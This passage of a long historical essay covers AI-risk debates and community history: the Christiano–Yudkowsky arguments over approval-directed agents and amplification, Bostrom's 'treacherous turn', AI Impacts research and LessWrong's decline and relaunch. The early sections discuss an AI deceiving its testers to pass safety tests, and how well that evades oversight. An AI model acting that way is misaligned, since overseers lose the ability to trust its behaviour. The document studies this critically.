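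Yudkowsky disagreed. As Christiano summarised the objection in a comment, a machine that predicts people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get their idea of utility slightly wrong, and kill them because that was the best action under its formula. Christiano was "not impressed". He thought any human would find this a comically bad prediction, so the dispute was over whether a machine would also notice that it was bad, or at least uncertain.

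Another commenter, Ryan Carey, raised a more difficult problem. He agreed that actions close to ordinary human behaviour would probably be safe, but Arthur picks the action with the highest score, not an ordinary one. Suppose its predictions are badly wrong for only one action in a million. If it picked at random from the actions that look acceptable, it would almost never hit a mistake, but if it searches a billion actions for the best rating, about a thousand of them will be mistakes, and just one with an undeserved top score can beat every good action. The crater therefore protects a machine that stays near familiar behaviour much better than one that searches widely. Christiano had partly anticipated this in the original post, where he said that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them.

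### Amplifying the judge

If an overseer can't be trusted to rate an action he doesn't understand, he has to be able to understand what the machine does. Christiano wrote that users would need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their machines, although they could take a few days over a decision that a machine makes in seconds. His later work on amplification was about how to keep the overseer more capable than the machine.

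The procedure starts with a human, $H$, and a weak assistant, $A_0$. In the amplification step, the human answers difficult questions by dividing them into parts and giving the parts to many copies of the assistant. This team is slow, but more capable than either the human or the assistant alone. In the distillation step, programmers train a new assistant to behave as the team would, only faster. They then give the human copies of the new assistant and begin again:

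$$A_{n+1}=\mathrm{Distil}\bigl(\mathrm{Amplify}(H,A_n)\bigr).$$

At each stage, a team that includes a person supervises a new AI assistant only slightly different from the ones already on the team. If each stage preserves good intentions, the last assistant will have them too, however capable it has become.

In 2018 MIRI published Yudkowsky's objections to this plan, with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky's first objection was that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The person can't order the meal they want because they don't know which symbols are about food. Yudkowsky thought the people in a large organisation would be in the same position if they each worked for one day, passed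 messages along and never saw the whole problem. He asked how people who could learn at most some algebra in a day would ever invent an advanced method of training neural networks, unless they were unknowingly carrying out the steps of some other mind. If they were, their good character would have no effect on what that mind did.

Christiano replied that he was not relying on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought a system becomes dangerous through specific kinds of optimisation, so he wanted to start with weak agents that did none of these and combine them without introducing any. He admitted that well-meaning agents could still carry out a dangerous search together. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces that each worker understands. Christiano proposed to settle this by finding simple tasks and running experiments,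 and he wanted Yudkowsky to name in advance a task that the method would fail at. This offer was unusual in these debates, where the reading group's participants had refuted each other's proposals with imagined machines.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could check the results. Suppose you train a machine to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. You can easily test whether a program solves the cube, but not whether it does only that. It might also use the computer's memory chips to transmit mobile phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because it would have exactly that person's intentions. Yudkowsky thought this was the most interesting part of Christiano's idea, but he also thought a perfect imitator would have to be extraordinarily powerful. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator and still can't imitate one without pencil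 and paper. Building the imitator would therefore require the kind of machine the plan was supposed to make safe.

Christiano agreed about perfect imitation but said his approach didn't depend on it. He wanted a smarter overseer with access to the weaker agent's internal reasoning, and ways to find the situations in which an agent would behave worst. If somebody convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". His answer replaced the objection with two problems that he acknowledged were unsolved. Language models, which first learn by predicting text that people wrote, can now do useful work as imperfect imitations of people, well short of superintelligence. That counts against Yudkowsky's view of how powerful a system must be to imitate people usefully, but it doesn't show that good intentions would survive when thousands of imitations work together.

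Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about efficiency. Yudkowsky understood Christiano's plan as training a million predictors and testing them against real people, each thinking for a day, to catch the dishonest ones. He estimated this could take 14 million tests, or about 38,000 years of human thought. Christiano replied that he had mentioned this method in an earlier conversation only as one possibility, had since become pessimistic about it, and hoped a handful of tests per bad predictor would be enough. He agreed that a system a million times slower than its rivals would be useless, and thought even one ten times slower would be almost hopeless. The two had discussed the plan at length in private, and without Christiano's inserted replies, readers would have mistaken a method he had discarded for his current one.

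Yudkowsky concluded that Christiano's plan could not produce an aligned machine unless somebody already had an aligned superintelligence, but he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties but argued that MIRI's programme faced them too. He thought work on decision theory or logical uncertainty looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He said it might help most if researchers gave up large-scale machine learning, but he considered giving it up a very serious handicap.

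### Bostrom's argument in numbered steps

John Danaher, an academic who writes on law and philosophy, used his blog for close reading. He published Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014) on 29 July, seven weeks before the reading group began. Bostrom had not set out his case for disaster formally, so Danaher rebuilt it as premises and conclusions:

1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
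2. Almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.
3. Most final goals give a machine reason to acquire resources without limit.
4. So the first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, goals unlike ours and a reason to take resources.
5. People are made of useful resources and depend on many more.
6. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that wipe people out.

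Because the argument is laid out in steps, a critic has to show which one is wrong. Danaher considered the objection that engineers would test a machine in a closed environment before releasing it, as they do with self-driving cars. He noticed that this objection disputes none of the premises and only suggests a way to avoid the conclusion. Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, in which a machine with bad goals would pass the tests in order to be released.

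Danaher thought this answer had troubling implications. If we should expect good behaviour from safe and dangerous machines alike, no amount of testing could rule out danger, and a dangerous machine might already exist and be hiding. He suspected that Bostrom, who reasons by updating probabilities on evidence, would treat a long record of good behaviour as some evidence of safety, but he couldn't find this qualification in the chapter.

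Whether passing tests should count as evidence that a machine is safe depends on how well a dangerous machine can pretend. Suppose you start out 10 per cent sure that a machine is dangerous. If a dangerous machine never slips, it will pass 300 tests just as a safe one would, and you should still be 10 per cent sure afterwards. If it has a 1 per cent chance of giving itself away in each test, it has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300, and your estimate should fall to roughly 0.5 per cent. Bostrom's argument therefore requires a machine that is already very good at deception when testing starts. Engineers who begin with weaker machines have some hope of catching a dangerous one that is not yet good at deception.

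Nobody left a comment on the post, although the reading group later discussed the same argument at length.

### Historical data at AI Impacts

Grace's work for AI Impacts consisted mostly of collecting facts about the past, unlike her reading group or Danaher's blog. She and Christiano had created the project's website, and MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) announced that a donation had paid for a better version. In *The AI Impacts Blog*, Grace (2015) justified the project by arguing that it matters whether people have seven years or seventy to prepare for human-level AI, and that existing evidence can improve our guesses.

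One of Grace's first subjects was whether AI might improve suddenly. People often cited nuclear weapons as a technology that had done so, and she checked whether this was true. She wrote in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) equated the jump in power per kilogram with about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

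The result changes if you measure cost. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, estimated that an early bomb equivalent to 200,000 tonnes of TNT cost about $25 million to make, or $125 for each tonne of TNT it replaced. She found surprisingly little information on the price of earlier explosives, but as far as she could tell, the bomb was not much cheaper for its power at first. Anyone predicting a sudden jump in AI would therefore have to say what would jump, because a machine might be far more capable than any before it and still cost more than the people it could replace.

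In *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), she guessed that the jump happened because nuclear reactions store about 100,000 times as much energy by weight as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. Explosives could not improve gradually across that gap. It's not obvious that AI has a similar gap, but people can at least look for one.

The project continued for years, and by April 2020 AI Impacts had examined 37 technological trends and listed ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure. Grace and her colleagues had gone looking for such cases, so the list shows that large jumps happen but is a poor guide to how often. Their data on expert opinion was harder to use. The Future of Life Institute described a survey of 352 AI researchers whose answers implied an even chance that AI would outperform people at almost everything by 2060.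 Their answers to a very similar question implied a date 75 years later.

### Essays for a general audience

Tim Urban and Scott Alexander reached people who would not have joined a reading group. Urban's blog, Wait But Why, explained big subjects to beginners with jokes and stick-figure drawings. In January 2015 he published two long posts on AI that drew heavily on *Superintelligence*. Two months later, a participant in the reading group asked for a short summary, and nobody mentioned Urban's posts. That August, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) recommended them to readers who wanted something shorter and easier than the book. GiveWell called the posts "highly informal" and didn't endorse everything in them, but thought they were a good introduction.

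Alexander wrote about AI on Slate Star Codex between posts on psychiatry, politics and statistics. He could be funny there and leave an argument slightly unfinished, which he had found hard on LessWrong. In May 2015 he responded to the claim that only outsiders took AI risk seriously by collecting statements from AI researchers who did. The collection was useful evidence about what experts believed, but it couldn't show how many disagreed.

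A large general audience also kept raising the same questions. A reader commenting on a later review of a book on AI risk at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's next blog, explained that an advanced AI would know what its makers wanted but probably not care. The reader wrote that evolution "designed" people to have as many surviving children as possible, yet hardly anybody organises their life around that. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction between knowing and caring to Amodei in October 2013.

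### Replies in other places

Readers who found a blog post through links, feeds or friends had to decide where to respond. When Christiano announced his post on approval-directed agents, he asked for comments on particular sentences at Medium and for broader discussion on the forum where he had posted the link. One reader did both, writing on the forum that the proposal looked promising and that most of their comments at Medium were more critical and didn't reflect their overall opinion.

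LessWrong let users submit links to blog posts, but few people seem to have liked this. *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1*, an early 2017 post about reviving the site, describes its author's "ugh" reaction to being taken elsewhere. Commenters explained that clicking on such a post led straight to the blog, bypassing any discussion on LessWrong, and that the submitter couldn't add a description. One commenter opened a link only if an existing comment gave a reason to, which made it hard for a link to get its first comment.

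Copying the whole text to LessWrong would have solved this, and the post's author recalled that the feed for its Main section still had about 10,000 subscribers. But one new blogger would copy posts there only under a pseudonym, to keep the option of writing about some subjects later. Gordon Seidoh Worley said he couldn't share LessWrong articles with most people because the site wasn't respectable outside its own circle, while even an anonymous blog was at least neutral. As more writers kept their posts off LessWrong, the site had less to offer its remaining readers.

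Much of the conversation had moved to Facebook. According to the 2017 post, good discussions started there with very little effort, and it helped that page owners could delete comments from anyone who became annoying. Another user described the result as "walled gardens". A writer on Facebook got quick replies from people they knew, without strangers picking at minor points. But people outside that circle often couldn't see the discussion, and even those who had taken part would struggle to find it a year later. A good objection made there might never reach the next person who wrote about the same idea.

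Readers of a copied post could miss the author's later corrections. In the original text on approval-directed agents, Christiano argued that nobody could produce such an agent by a blind search through possible programs, and that researchers were unlikely to build advanced AI that way. Modern machine learning is quite close to such a search. He later decided that such a search could probably work, and a note was added saying so when the post was republished as part of a sequence. The copy on Arbital still has the old conclusion, without the note.

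## How LessWrong declined, 2013–2017

LessWrong's traffic began to fall in early 2012, but the number of people who posted, commented and voted each month held up fairly well until 2015, then dropped sharply. Users argued at length about the reasons for the decline, especially in the comments on two posts. In *LessWrong 2.0* (2015), Vaniver asked whether to repair the site or close it. In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016), Salamon tried to bring the site's writers back.

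### Readers and active users

*LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* covers nearly the whole life of the original site. Google Analytics recorded 52.2 million page views, or about 18,000 a day, and 19.7 million visits in that time. Both measures declined from early 2012 until a small rise at the end of 2016.

Page views are a poor measure of discussion. The most viewed posts included "How to Be Happy", with 551,000 views, and "How to Beat Procrastination", with 378,000. None of the top 20 was mainly about AI. Many of these readers probably came from search engines and never looked at the comments.

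*Data Analysis of LW* (2019) counts logged-in users instead. Its author, who did analytics for the team that later rebuilt the site, found that most measures peaked around 2011 and then stayed level or fell slowly until 2015. The author called the next two years "The Great Decline", when fewer people posted, commented, voted or logged in to read. Just before the relaunch, the site had essentially no first-time commenters. The author only half trusted this analysis, but thought the broad picture was right.

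Conversation seems to have declined more than posting. One reader of *history of lesswrong some data graphics* (2018), a set of charts, commented that posts per day had stayed stable while comments per post slowly declined. Another missed the days when LessWrong got hundreds of comments a day and he had to write his own program to keep up. In 2015, a user called qsz, quoted by Vaniver, counted only seven people who had earned more than 100 karma in the previous 30 days. A total of 58 was enough for the top 15, and an author could reach that with six upvotes on one Main post, since each was worth ten points.

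### The writers who left

The obvious explanation for the decline is that the best writers left. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction around 2013. Alexander started Slate Star Codex in February 2013. Traffic had begun to fall about a year before these changes, and participation collapsed about two years after them.

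The end of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story fits the second date better. Timelines Wiki dates the last instalment to 14 March 2015, and Vaniver mentioned the story as one way newcomers found LessWrong. The site may have lost a source of new users just as older users were leaving, though it's unclear how many people had arrived that way.

Vaniver thought the departures were partly a success. He compared LessWrong to a booster rocket, which lifts its payload and then falls away. MIRI now had money and publicity, so Yudkowsky could do research instead of writing to attract support. Vaniver also suggested that people had said what there was to say about rationality and didn't know what to write next.

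*Effectively Less Altruistically Wrong Codex* (2015) complained that nobody was doing anything about the decline. One commenter said that people who want to get things done learn that posting achieves very little, so everyone should hope they leave. His examples were MIRI, GiveWell and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. But MIRI and GiveWell are older than LessWrong, so only CFAR fits his argument. Someone replied that a forum collects useful thought from people taking a break from their jobs, and draws on a wider range of people than a single organisation does.

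Some writers had stayed close to the community but no longer needed the website. One of them told Vaniver in a reply that she had a list of half-finished ideas for posts. She could mention an idea at a party or to her roommates without having to write an essay and have people judge whether it was in the right section, but then only her friends could hear it and respond.

Alexander described the remaining users as "some kind of pack of unquiet spirits" haunting a site that its founders had abandoned. Vaniver explained how the losses could compound, since less writing attracts fewer visitors, who then write less. This makes the two-year delay less surprising, because a few departures may not empty a forum at once, but each gives the remaining users less reason to stay.

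### Standards and downvotes

Yudkowsky had told LessWrong's users early on that a forum decays unless its members push out bad contributions, which made downvoting a kind of duty. By 2015 many users thought the downvoting had gone too far. In the comments on *Effectively Less Altruistically Wrong Codex*, people suggested downvoting less and writing "great post" under things they liked. One commenter said that readers might downvote even an interesting idea if they found it doubtful, because they worried that others would otherwise think LessWrong accepted it. He proposed putting labels such as "speculation" in post titles so that nobody could mistake a guess for a firm claim.

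A blogger who commented on Salamon's essay agreed that posting had been intimidating, but didn't entirely mind, because it meant almost every post was good. Another user complained that standards had been too loose. In his view, LessWrong began with readers who wanted to learn rationality, then did essentially nothing about an influx of people who only wanted to debate philosophy and hadn't read Yudkowsky's sequences. He had almost stopped commenting because it was no longer rewarding. Someone answered that "read the sequences" was often a bad reply, since a newcomer who read them might find the same objection in the old comments, still unanswered.

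These norms date from 2009, and the site grew under them for about two years, so they cannot have caused the decline by themselves. They may have done more harm later, because an author in 2015 still risked harsh criticism but had fewer well-informed readers than an author in 2011.

LessWrong turned off downvotes on 1 December 2016. If fear of downvotes had been the main thing keeping people away, they should then have come back and stayed. Activity rose that month, but Salamon had published her appeal a few days earlier, and the rise soon faded although downvotes were still off.

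The test is weak because removing downvotes also removed a way of hiding bad posts. In *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1*, Qiaochu_Yuan said he badly missed downvotes. He argued that readers notice little improvement until most of the bad material is gone. Another commenter pointed out that some good writers will visit a site where 30 per cent of the content is bad but not one where half of it is, so a site with too many bad posts also loses the good posts those writers would have written. A third noted that habits take time to change. A month was probably too short to measure any of these effects.

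### Mass downvoting

LessWrong turned off downvotes because mass downvoting, in which one person votes against everything somebody else has written, had been a problem for more than two years. Users began to discuss it in June 2014, and on 3 July the moderator Kaj Sotala announced that he had banned Eugine_Nier for doing it to several users. According to Timelines Wiki, Eugine_Nier apparently returned that December as Azathoth123. In December 2015 the site banned another account, VoiceOfRa, for retributive downvoting.

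A former moderator explained in a comment on Salamon's essay why banning accounts didn't work. One fake account would post comments and others would upvote them, giving the first enough karma to downvote people Eugine_Nier disliked. Each point of karma allowed four downvotes, so 25 fake upvotes allowed 100 downvotes. Moderators could delete comments and ban users, but opening a new account took about ten seconds. They also could not reverse a banned account's votes or find accounts that voted without ever posting.

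The moderator wanted a copy of the voting records with the names removed, so that he would not be influenced by whom he liked. He expected to try many ways of spotting abuse, because a simple rule was easy to evade. If he looked for people who had downvoted every comment by a particular user, an attacker could escape detection by skipping one comment. He would also flag an innocent person who had downvoted a newcomer's only comment. He said the site's technical support cited privacy when refusing his requests for direct access.

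He thought it was pointless to invite new writers to a site where Eugine_Nier would downvote all women and anyone who disagreed with him. New users were especially vulnerable, because they could mistake one man's votes for the opinion of the whole community. Another user, commenting on Vaniver's post, remembered that political debates on LessWrong had been lively until mass downvoting turned them into arguments about downvoting.

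The affair's timing fits the collapse in participation fairly well, but it started too late to explain the loss of readers from 2012. There is no count of the people it drove away. Vaniver didn't include it among his causes of the decline in December 2015, although VoiceOfRa was banned that month. The affair probably made a bad situation worse, particularly for newcomers.

### Software and ownership

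The moderator depended on Trike Apps, which maintained LessWrong for free, so he could hardly threaten to fire its staff. He admitted that he had never asked Yudkowsky who had the final say when a moderator and the company disagreed.

Many users didn't know who owned the site. One of them, Alexandros, asked Salamon whether the owners were the three organizations whose logos appeared at the top of the page. He thought Yudkowsky still had a veto, but others replied that MIRI owned LessWrong, and that Yudkowsky had once said he couldn't delete a post because of the site's internal politics. Someone who had been coordinating improvements said another obstacle was that some people felt entitled to design changes and others felt entitled to spend money, but no one felt entitled to do both.

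Volunteers couldn't do much either. The site ran on an early version of Reddit's code, with old software libraries and very few comments in the code. A programmer who tried to help spent four to six hours reading it, estimated that his first small change would take another 10 to 15, and gave up. He had wanted to add a link that let administrators see who had voted on a comment, which would have helped the moderator catch fake accounts.

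One person estimated that repairing the site would take 100 hours at $100 an hour, or $10,000. Another thought $100,000 or more was realistic, and offered to rewrite the whole site in a year for slightly less than that.

LessWrong's software helps explain why nobody fixed the site's other problems, but not why people started to leave, since the site had used much the same software when it was popular. An owner with programmers could have given moderators the voting records in 2014, or changed the confusing division between Main and Discussion. Users debated such changes during those years but couldn't make them.

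### Rival sites

Users also had more places to go. Alexandros wrote that Slate Star Codex now dwarfed LessWrong, and he blamed LessWrong's rule against politics. Scott Alexander had given that rule as one of his reasons for starting Slate Star Codex. Others thought the political comments on the blog were a good argument for keeping the rule. A user who moderated several subreddits said he had to ban people every few hours whenever one of them touched on politics.

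Vaniver suspected that journalists could link to a one-man blog more safely than to LessWrong, whose reputation had suffered. In 2010 a user called Roko had posted a thought experiment, later called Roko's basilisk, about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it. One commenter on Salamon's essay avoided telling people about a CFAR workshop in case they associated it with the basilisk. But LessWrong kept growing after 2010, so the basilisk can't have been decisive in its decline.

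Two specialised sites opened shortly before participation fell. The EA Forum started in September 2014, and the IAFF opened to the public in March 2015. A commenter on *Effectively Less Altruistically Wrong Codex* recalled that readers had complained about too many posts on subjects they didn't care about and had asked for separate sections like Reddit's. LessWrong never made them, and the groups moved to separate websites. He didn't think this was so bad, because the people who remained still discussed subjects he liked.

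The IAFF was too small and too mathematical to explain much of LessWrong's decline, although the dates fit. Facebook and Slate Star Codex could have absorbed far more conversation. It is hard to tell whether these sites drew people away from a healthy forum or took in people who had already given up on it. The early fall in traffic suggests that LessWrong was already in trouble when the two new forums opened.

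### Vaniver's plan

Earlier in 2015, a post about LessWrong's decline had drawn 140 comments but led to no clear action. Vaniver prepared more carefully, speaking to Soares at MIRI and to Matt Fallshaw, who ran Trike Apps. They were willing to make changes and pay for them. He also found a programmer. Many of the writers who had left told him they were unhappy about the site's decline. Everyone who replied was interested in returning, and several had material they could prepare.

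These writers faced a coordination problem. Returning to LessWrong was worth each writer's time only if the others returned too, because otherwise they would lack an audience. Vaniver proposed that everyone go back at once.

He wasn't sure they should, however. In *LessWrong 2.0* he argued that the site had three useful roles, and something else might do each one better. It directed the community's attention to news and good writing, which an edited magazine or a page of links could do. It introduced newcomers to rationality, for which a wiki might work better than a series of blog posts by individual authors. It also advertised local meetings, but badly. When he looked from Austin, Texas, the site's map listed a meeting in Brussels among the five closest to him.

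He concluded that LessWrong should either do all three jobs properly or stop accepting posts and comments and become an archive. He leaned heavily towards archiving it, and suggested doing so at the end of December or on 5 March, the anniversary of its opening. He thought a site that looked abandoned gave visitors the wrong impression of the people who had built it.

One of the first users to reply, who had gone to several meetings in Paris, liked having the sequences, discussions and meetings in one place and said he probably wouldn't bother with separate sites. His reply shows a weakness in judging the three roles separately. A better meetings page elsewhere might reach more people, but someone who came for a meeting would no longer come across a post about AI.

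### A single conversational locus

LessWrong stayed open, and in late November 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, argued for reviving it. She said that humanity needed exceptionally good thinking to survive and that this community had a chance to help. To do so, its members would need to build on one another's work, both on technical AI safety and on wider questions about the world. This required what she called a single conversation, in which people share terms, reply to one another, and either fix an error or answer the person who pointed it out.

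Discussion works best when everyone has read the same things. A popular post on LessWrong could once be expected to reach everybody, and no other site had taken over that role. Good writing still appeared in many places, but a writer could publish an argument without having seen the objection to it.

Salamon gave the example of five people meeting. If each has an even chance of having read a certain post, the chance that all five have read it is about 3 per cent ($0.5^5$), compared with about 77 per cent if each has a 95 per cent chance. With even chances, someone nearly always has to explain the post before the group can discuss what follows from it. A site that most members read can therefore be much more useful than several sites that each reach half of them.

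Salamon had a harder time showing that a shared site would lead to better ideas. One commenter worried about dividing the discussion, but another questioned whether that was bad, since ideas on several sites reach different people. Someone else warned that people who think of themselves as a tribe are more prone to groupthink. Work on logical induction had also progressed through a small mathematical forum and in-person conversations after LessWrong stopped being everyone's shared reading. Salamon's argument is stronger for questions such as AI strategy, where many people have something to add and a good objection can easily go unnoticed.

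Another reply supported her on social grounds. Its writer thought people would draw boundaries around their community whatever happened. Letting people earn a place by reasoning well on a public website seemed better than basing membership on Berkeley party invitations or Facebook friendships.

Alexandros agreed that the community needed a centre but thought a community blog would fail again, because strong writers like their independence. He wanted to archive LessWrong and build a page of links to other people's sites, like the technology site Hacker News, under one leader with clear authority. Salamon nominated Vaniver as the leader, and many others agreed. To address the ownership problem, which had been discussed for years, she also offered to find the people at MIRI and Trike Apps who could give him control.

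A user who had deleted his account said he had left because the posts weren't good, not because of the software, though he thought a better design wouldn't hurt. He compared the discussion to nominating a committee to design an algorithm for choosing lunch when there was a burger restaurant across the street. He said people who wanted a good forum should write good posts for it.

Old contributors did return to LessWrong for a short time, and *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1* described a week or two of heavy activity. Some decent posts followed, but by 19 January 2017 its author no longer felt the same excitement and was disappointed by the comments. The rise in traffic was small compared with what the site had lost since 2012.

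The burst supports part of Vaniver's theory. A public appeal could bring writers back together, so at least some of them had stayed away because the others had. But the site they returned to still split posts between two sections, Main and Discussion. One regular reader of Discussion, where most people now posted, found Salamon's essay only through a Facebook link because the editors had promoted it to Main. By one count on Feedly, a service for following websites, 11,000 people subscribed to Main's feed and 96 to Discussion's, so the people most likely to want new posts often didn't get them.

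Vaniver thought the effort had lost momentum when the best available response to downvote abuse was to turn off downvotes. In January 2017 he announced that he and others were creating an organisation with LessWrong as its main project, and that they had decided it would be easier to replace the software than to repair it. His optimistic estimate was that they could begin moving the database in two weeks, but the new site did not open for public testing until 20 September.

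## The relaunch of LessWrong, 2017–2018

Vaniver (Matthew Graves) took the job Salamon had nominated him for. Users called him LessWrong's "benevolent dictator for life", a programmers' term for the person with the final say on a project. He could approve changes, but the site still needed someone to make them. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, Vaniver (2017) admitted that he lacked some of the necessary skills and had never had time to make the site his priority. Earlier that year he had talked to Oliver Habryka, who joined the project and did most of the work from then on.

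Habryka had put off working on LessWrong for several months because he vaguely expected Arbital to solve its problems. By September 2017 he and Ben Pace were running the project full-time, and Graves supported them part-time from MIRI. Eric Rogstad, who had left Arbital that year, helped with the architecture. Harmanas Chopra helped build the voting system and interview users, and Raymond Arnold did part-time web development.

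The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, gave the project $80,000, and Rogstad gave $10,000. The total of $90,000 paid for salaries and maintenance, and was close to the higher of users' estimates for repairing the old site. CFAR was the project's legal home and handled its accounts.

The team wrote new software instead of repairing the old site's copy of Reddit's code. Habryka said he could now add a feature such as link posts in an afternoon. On the old site, it would have taken three weeks to get everyone's permission and hire a contractor who could understand the code.

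### What the site was for

Habryka explained his plans in a long post about a week before the new site opened for public testing. He argued that any online forum will decay if nobody has the authority, money and motivation to fix problems as they arise, so people discussing LessWrong's decline should have been asking why anyone had expected it to succeed.

Habryka valued LessWrong as a place where people without credentials could contribute to serious research, write at whatever length an argument needed, and give their real reasons for believing something. He also adopted Salamon's argument for a single conversation and compared the community with physics. Physicists publish new ideas in journals, the best of these go into textbooks, and the next generation learns from them and writes new papers. In his comparison, LessWrong's users were like physicists with no journals and one textbook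 about ten years old. They had good discussions on Facebook, but a week later he couldn't remember them or easily link to them.

The new front page prominently featured three long works: Yudkowsky's sequences, a selection of Scott Alexander's essays, and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Users could also arrange their own or other people's posts into sequences, and readers could vote and comment on each sequence as a whole. This let people contribute by choosing and arranging posts without writing any. Habryka hoped that the best new sequences would join the older works on the front page, and that any of these works could be changed or replaced in response to strong enough criticism.

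The site recorded how much of each sequence a user had read, including what they had read on the old site. Anyone who finished a sequence could display a small badge beside their name. The badges would show who had done the shared reading that Salamon wanted. One commenter pointed out that letting the writer of a sequence add a quiz would make the badge better evidence and help readers remember the sequence.

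### Personal blogs and the front page

On the old site, an author had to choose between Main and Discussion. Under Habryka's plan, a post first appeared only on the author's own page, which worked like a blog, and on the front pages of users who subscribed to that author. An author with enough karma could then promote it to everyone's front page, or a moderator could do so with the author's permission. The software ordered the front page by karma and age, so a good post stayed near the top for a while before newer ones replaced it. Moderators also chose about three posts a week for readers who wanted only the best, and sent these out by email and feed.

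This arrangement let people publish rough ideas without putting them in front of the whole community. The team joked about a rule of "no politics, unless you're Scott", and thought that letting people write about politics on their own pages, but almost never promoting it, would have much the same effect.

The team also made it easy for bloggers to post on LessWrong while keeping their own blogs. According to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, administrators could connect a blog's feed to its author's account, and the site would then copy each new post in full. Elizabeth, who wrote the blog Aceso Under Glass, was already using this for posts with a particular tag. Full copies kept readers and their comments on LessWrong, unlike links on the old site.

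### Votes that grow with karma

On the old site every user's vote counted equally. Habryka argued that people who regularly produce good ideas are better at recognising them, so the new site gave more weight to votes from users with more karma. In the first version, a user with karma $K$ cast votes worth

$$w=\log_5 K.$$

Each extra point of voting weight on the new site takes five times as much karma. A vote from someone with 25 karma is worth 2 points, one from someone with 125 is worth 3, and one from someone with 15,625 is worth 6. Suppose three users with 25 karma each downvote a comment and one user with 15,625 upvotes it. The comment scores 0, whereas it would have scored −2 on the old site, where every vote counted as one point.

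The logarithm limits the advantage of established users. A user with 15,625 karma has 125 times as much as a user with 125, but only twice the voting weight. But the logarithm does little to stop someone with many fake accounts. One account with 3,125 karma casts a vote worth 5, while 25 accounts with 125 karma each have the same total karma and cast votes worth a combined 75. The site still needed moderators who could find such accounts.

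Habryka was also experimenting with "eigenkarma", in which a user's standing depends on upvotes from people who themselves have high standing. Google's original method of ranking web pages, PageRank, treats links in a similar way. Suppose Ann gives all her upvotes to Bob, Bob divides his equally between Ann and Cal, and Cal gives all his to Ann. If each person's trust flows to whomever they upvote, then

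$$k_A=\tfrac12 k_B+k_C,\qquad k_B=k_A,\qquad k_C=\tfrac12 k_B.$$

If the three shares add up to 1, Ann and Bob get 0.4 each and Cal gets 0.2. The equations have a solution even though the definition looks circular. But if two fake accounts, Dan and Eve, upvote only each other, their equations require them to have equal trust without fixing the amount. One commenter therefore proposed starting trust from a few accounts named in the site's settings. Dan and Eve would then have none until somebody trustworthy upvoted them. The commenter thought that a system treating all accounts equally would always be open to this attack, and that the team should not pursue that kind of fairness.

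IlyaShpitser, whose judgment on statistics Vaniver particularly trusted, expected any such scheme to fail. He said that people had learned to game PageRank once there was money in it, and that Google's search engine worked because its staff kept looking for abuse and changing a secret formula. More fundamentally, he objected that karma measures what a crowd likes. He saw readers upvote LessWrong's folk wisdom on subjects he knew about, and argued that adding up the opinions of people who don't understand a subject does not produce expertise. He preferred to look for the names of people he trusted.

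Kaj_Sotala replied that in his experience the comments with higher scores were consistently more interesting. He asked why anyone would read a forum whose readers had no idea what was good. Other users said they could hardly read the comments on Slate Star Codex, which had no votes, because the fastest typists' comments appeared first. These replies are good reasons for having votes, but they don't show that some people's votes should count for more. Giving established users heavier votes makes IlyaShpitser's problem slightly worse, because those users are the most likely to share the folk wisdom, and their favourite authors gain karma and heavier votes in turn.

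Vaniver doubted that the choice of formula mattered much. He thought that having votes at all had a huge benefit, that simple weighting added a small one, and that anything more complicated added little more. He would have been surprised if the correlation between scores under simple weighting and eigenkarma was below 0.8, and somewhat surprised if it was below 0.95.

Another criticism was that karma rewards quantity. Under *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, a commenter suggested a rough formula,

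$$K=\frac{(U-3D)\,P^{0.3}}{R},$$

where $U$ and $D$ are a user's total upvotes and downvotes, $P$ is the number of posts and comments they have written, and $R$ is the number of times people have read them. Suppose one user writes ten pieces that each get 100 readers and ten upvotes, and another writes 1,000 pieces that each get 100 readers and one upvote. By total votes the second is ahead by 1,000 to 100. By this formula the first is ahead, with about 0.20 to 0.08.

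One commenter objected that dividing by the number of readers would penalize popular articles, since people rarely upvote a post that already has a high score. Another defended the reward for quantity, arguing that with it, fake accounts take more work to build up and banned users lose more.

### Moderators and authors

Arnold and Habryka built the tools that the old site's moderators had lacked. A moderator could now see who had voted on a post and an account's IP address, and could set all of a user's past and future votes to zero.

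The team also planned to share moderation among a large group of trusted users, which it called the Sunshine Regiment. Members would be able to hide a comment temporarily or suspend an argument so that people could calm down. Any user above a certain karma level could mark a post as spam, which hid it from everyone but the moderators until they had checked it. The moderators would take this power away from anyone who misused it. The team hoped that people with small powers would step in before a dispute needed a ban, and that no single moderator would burn out.

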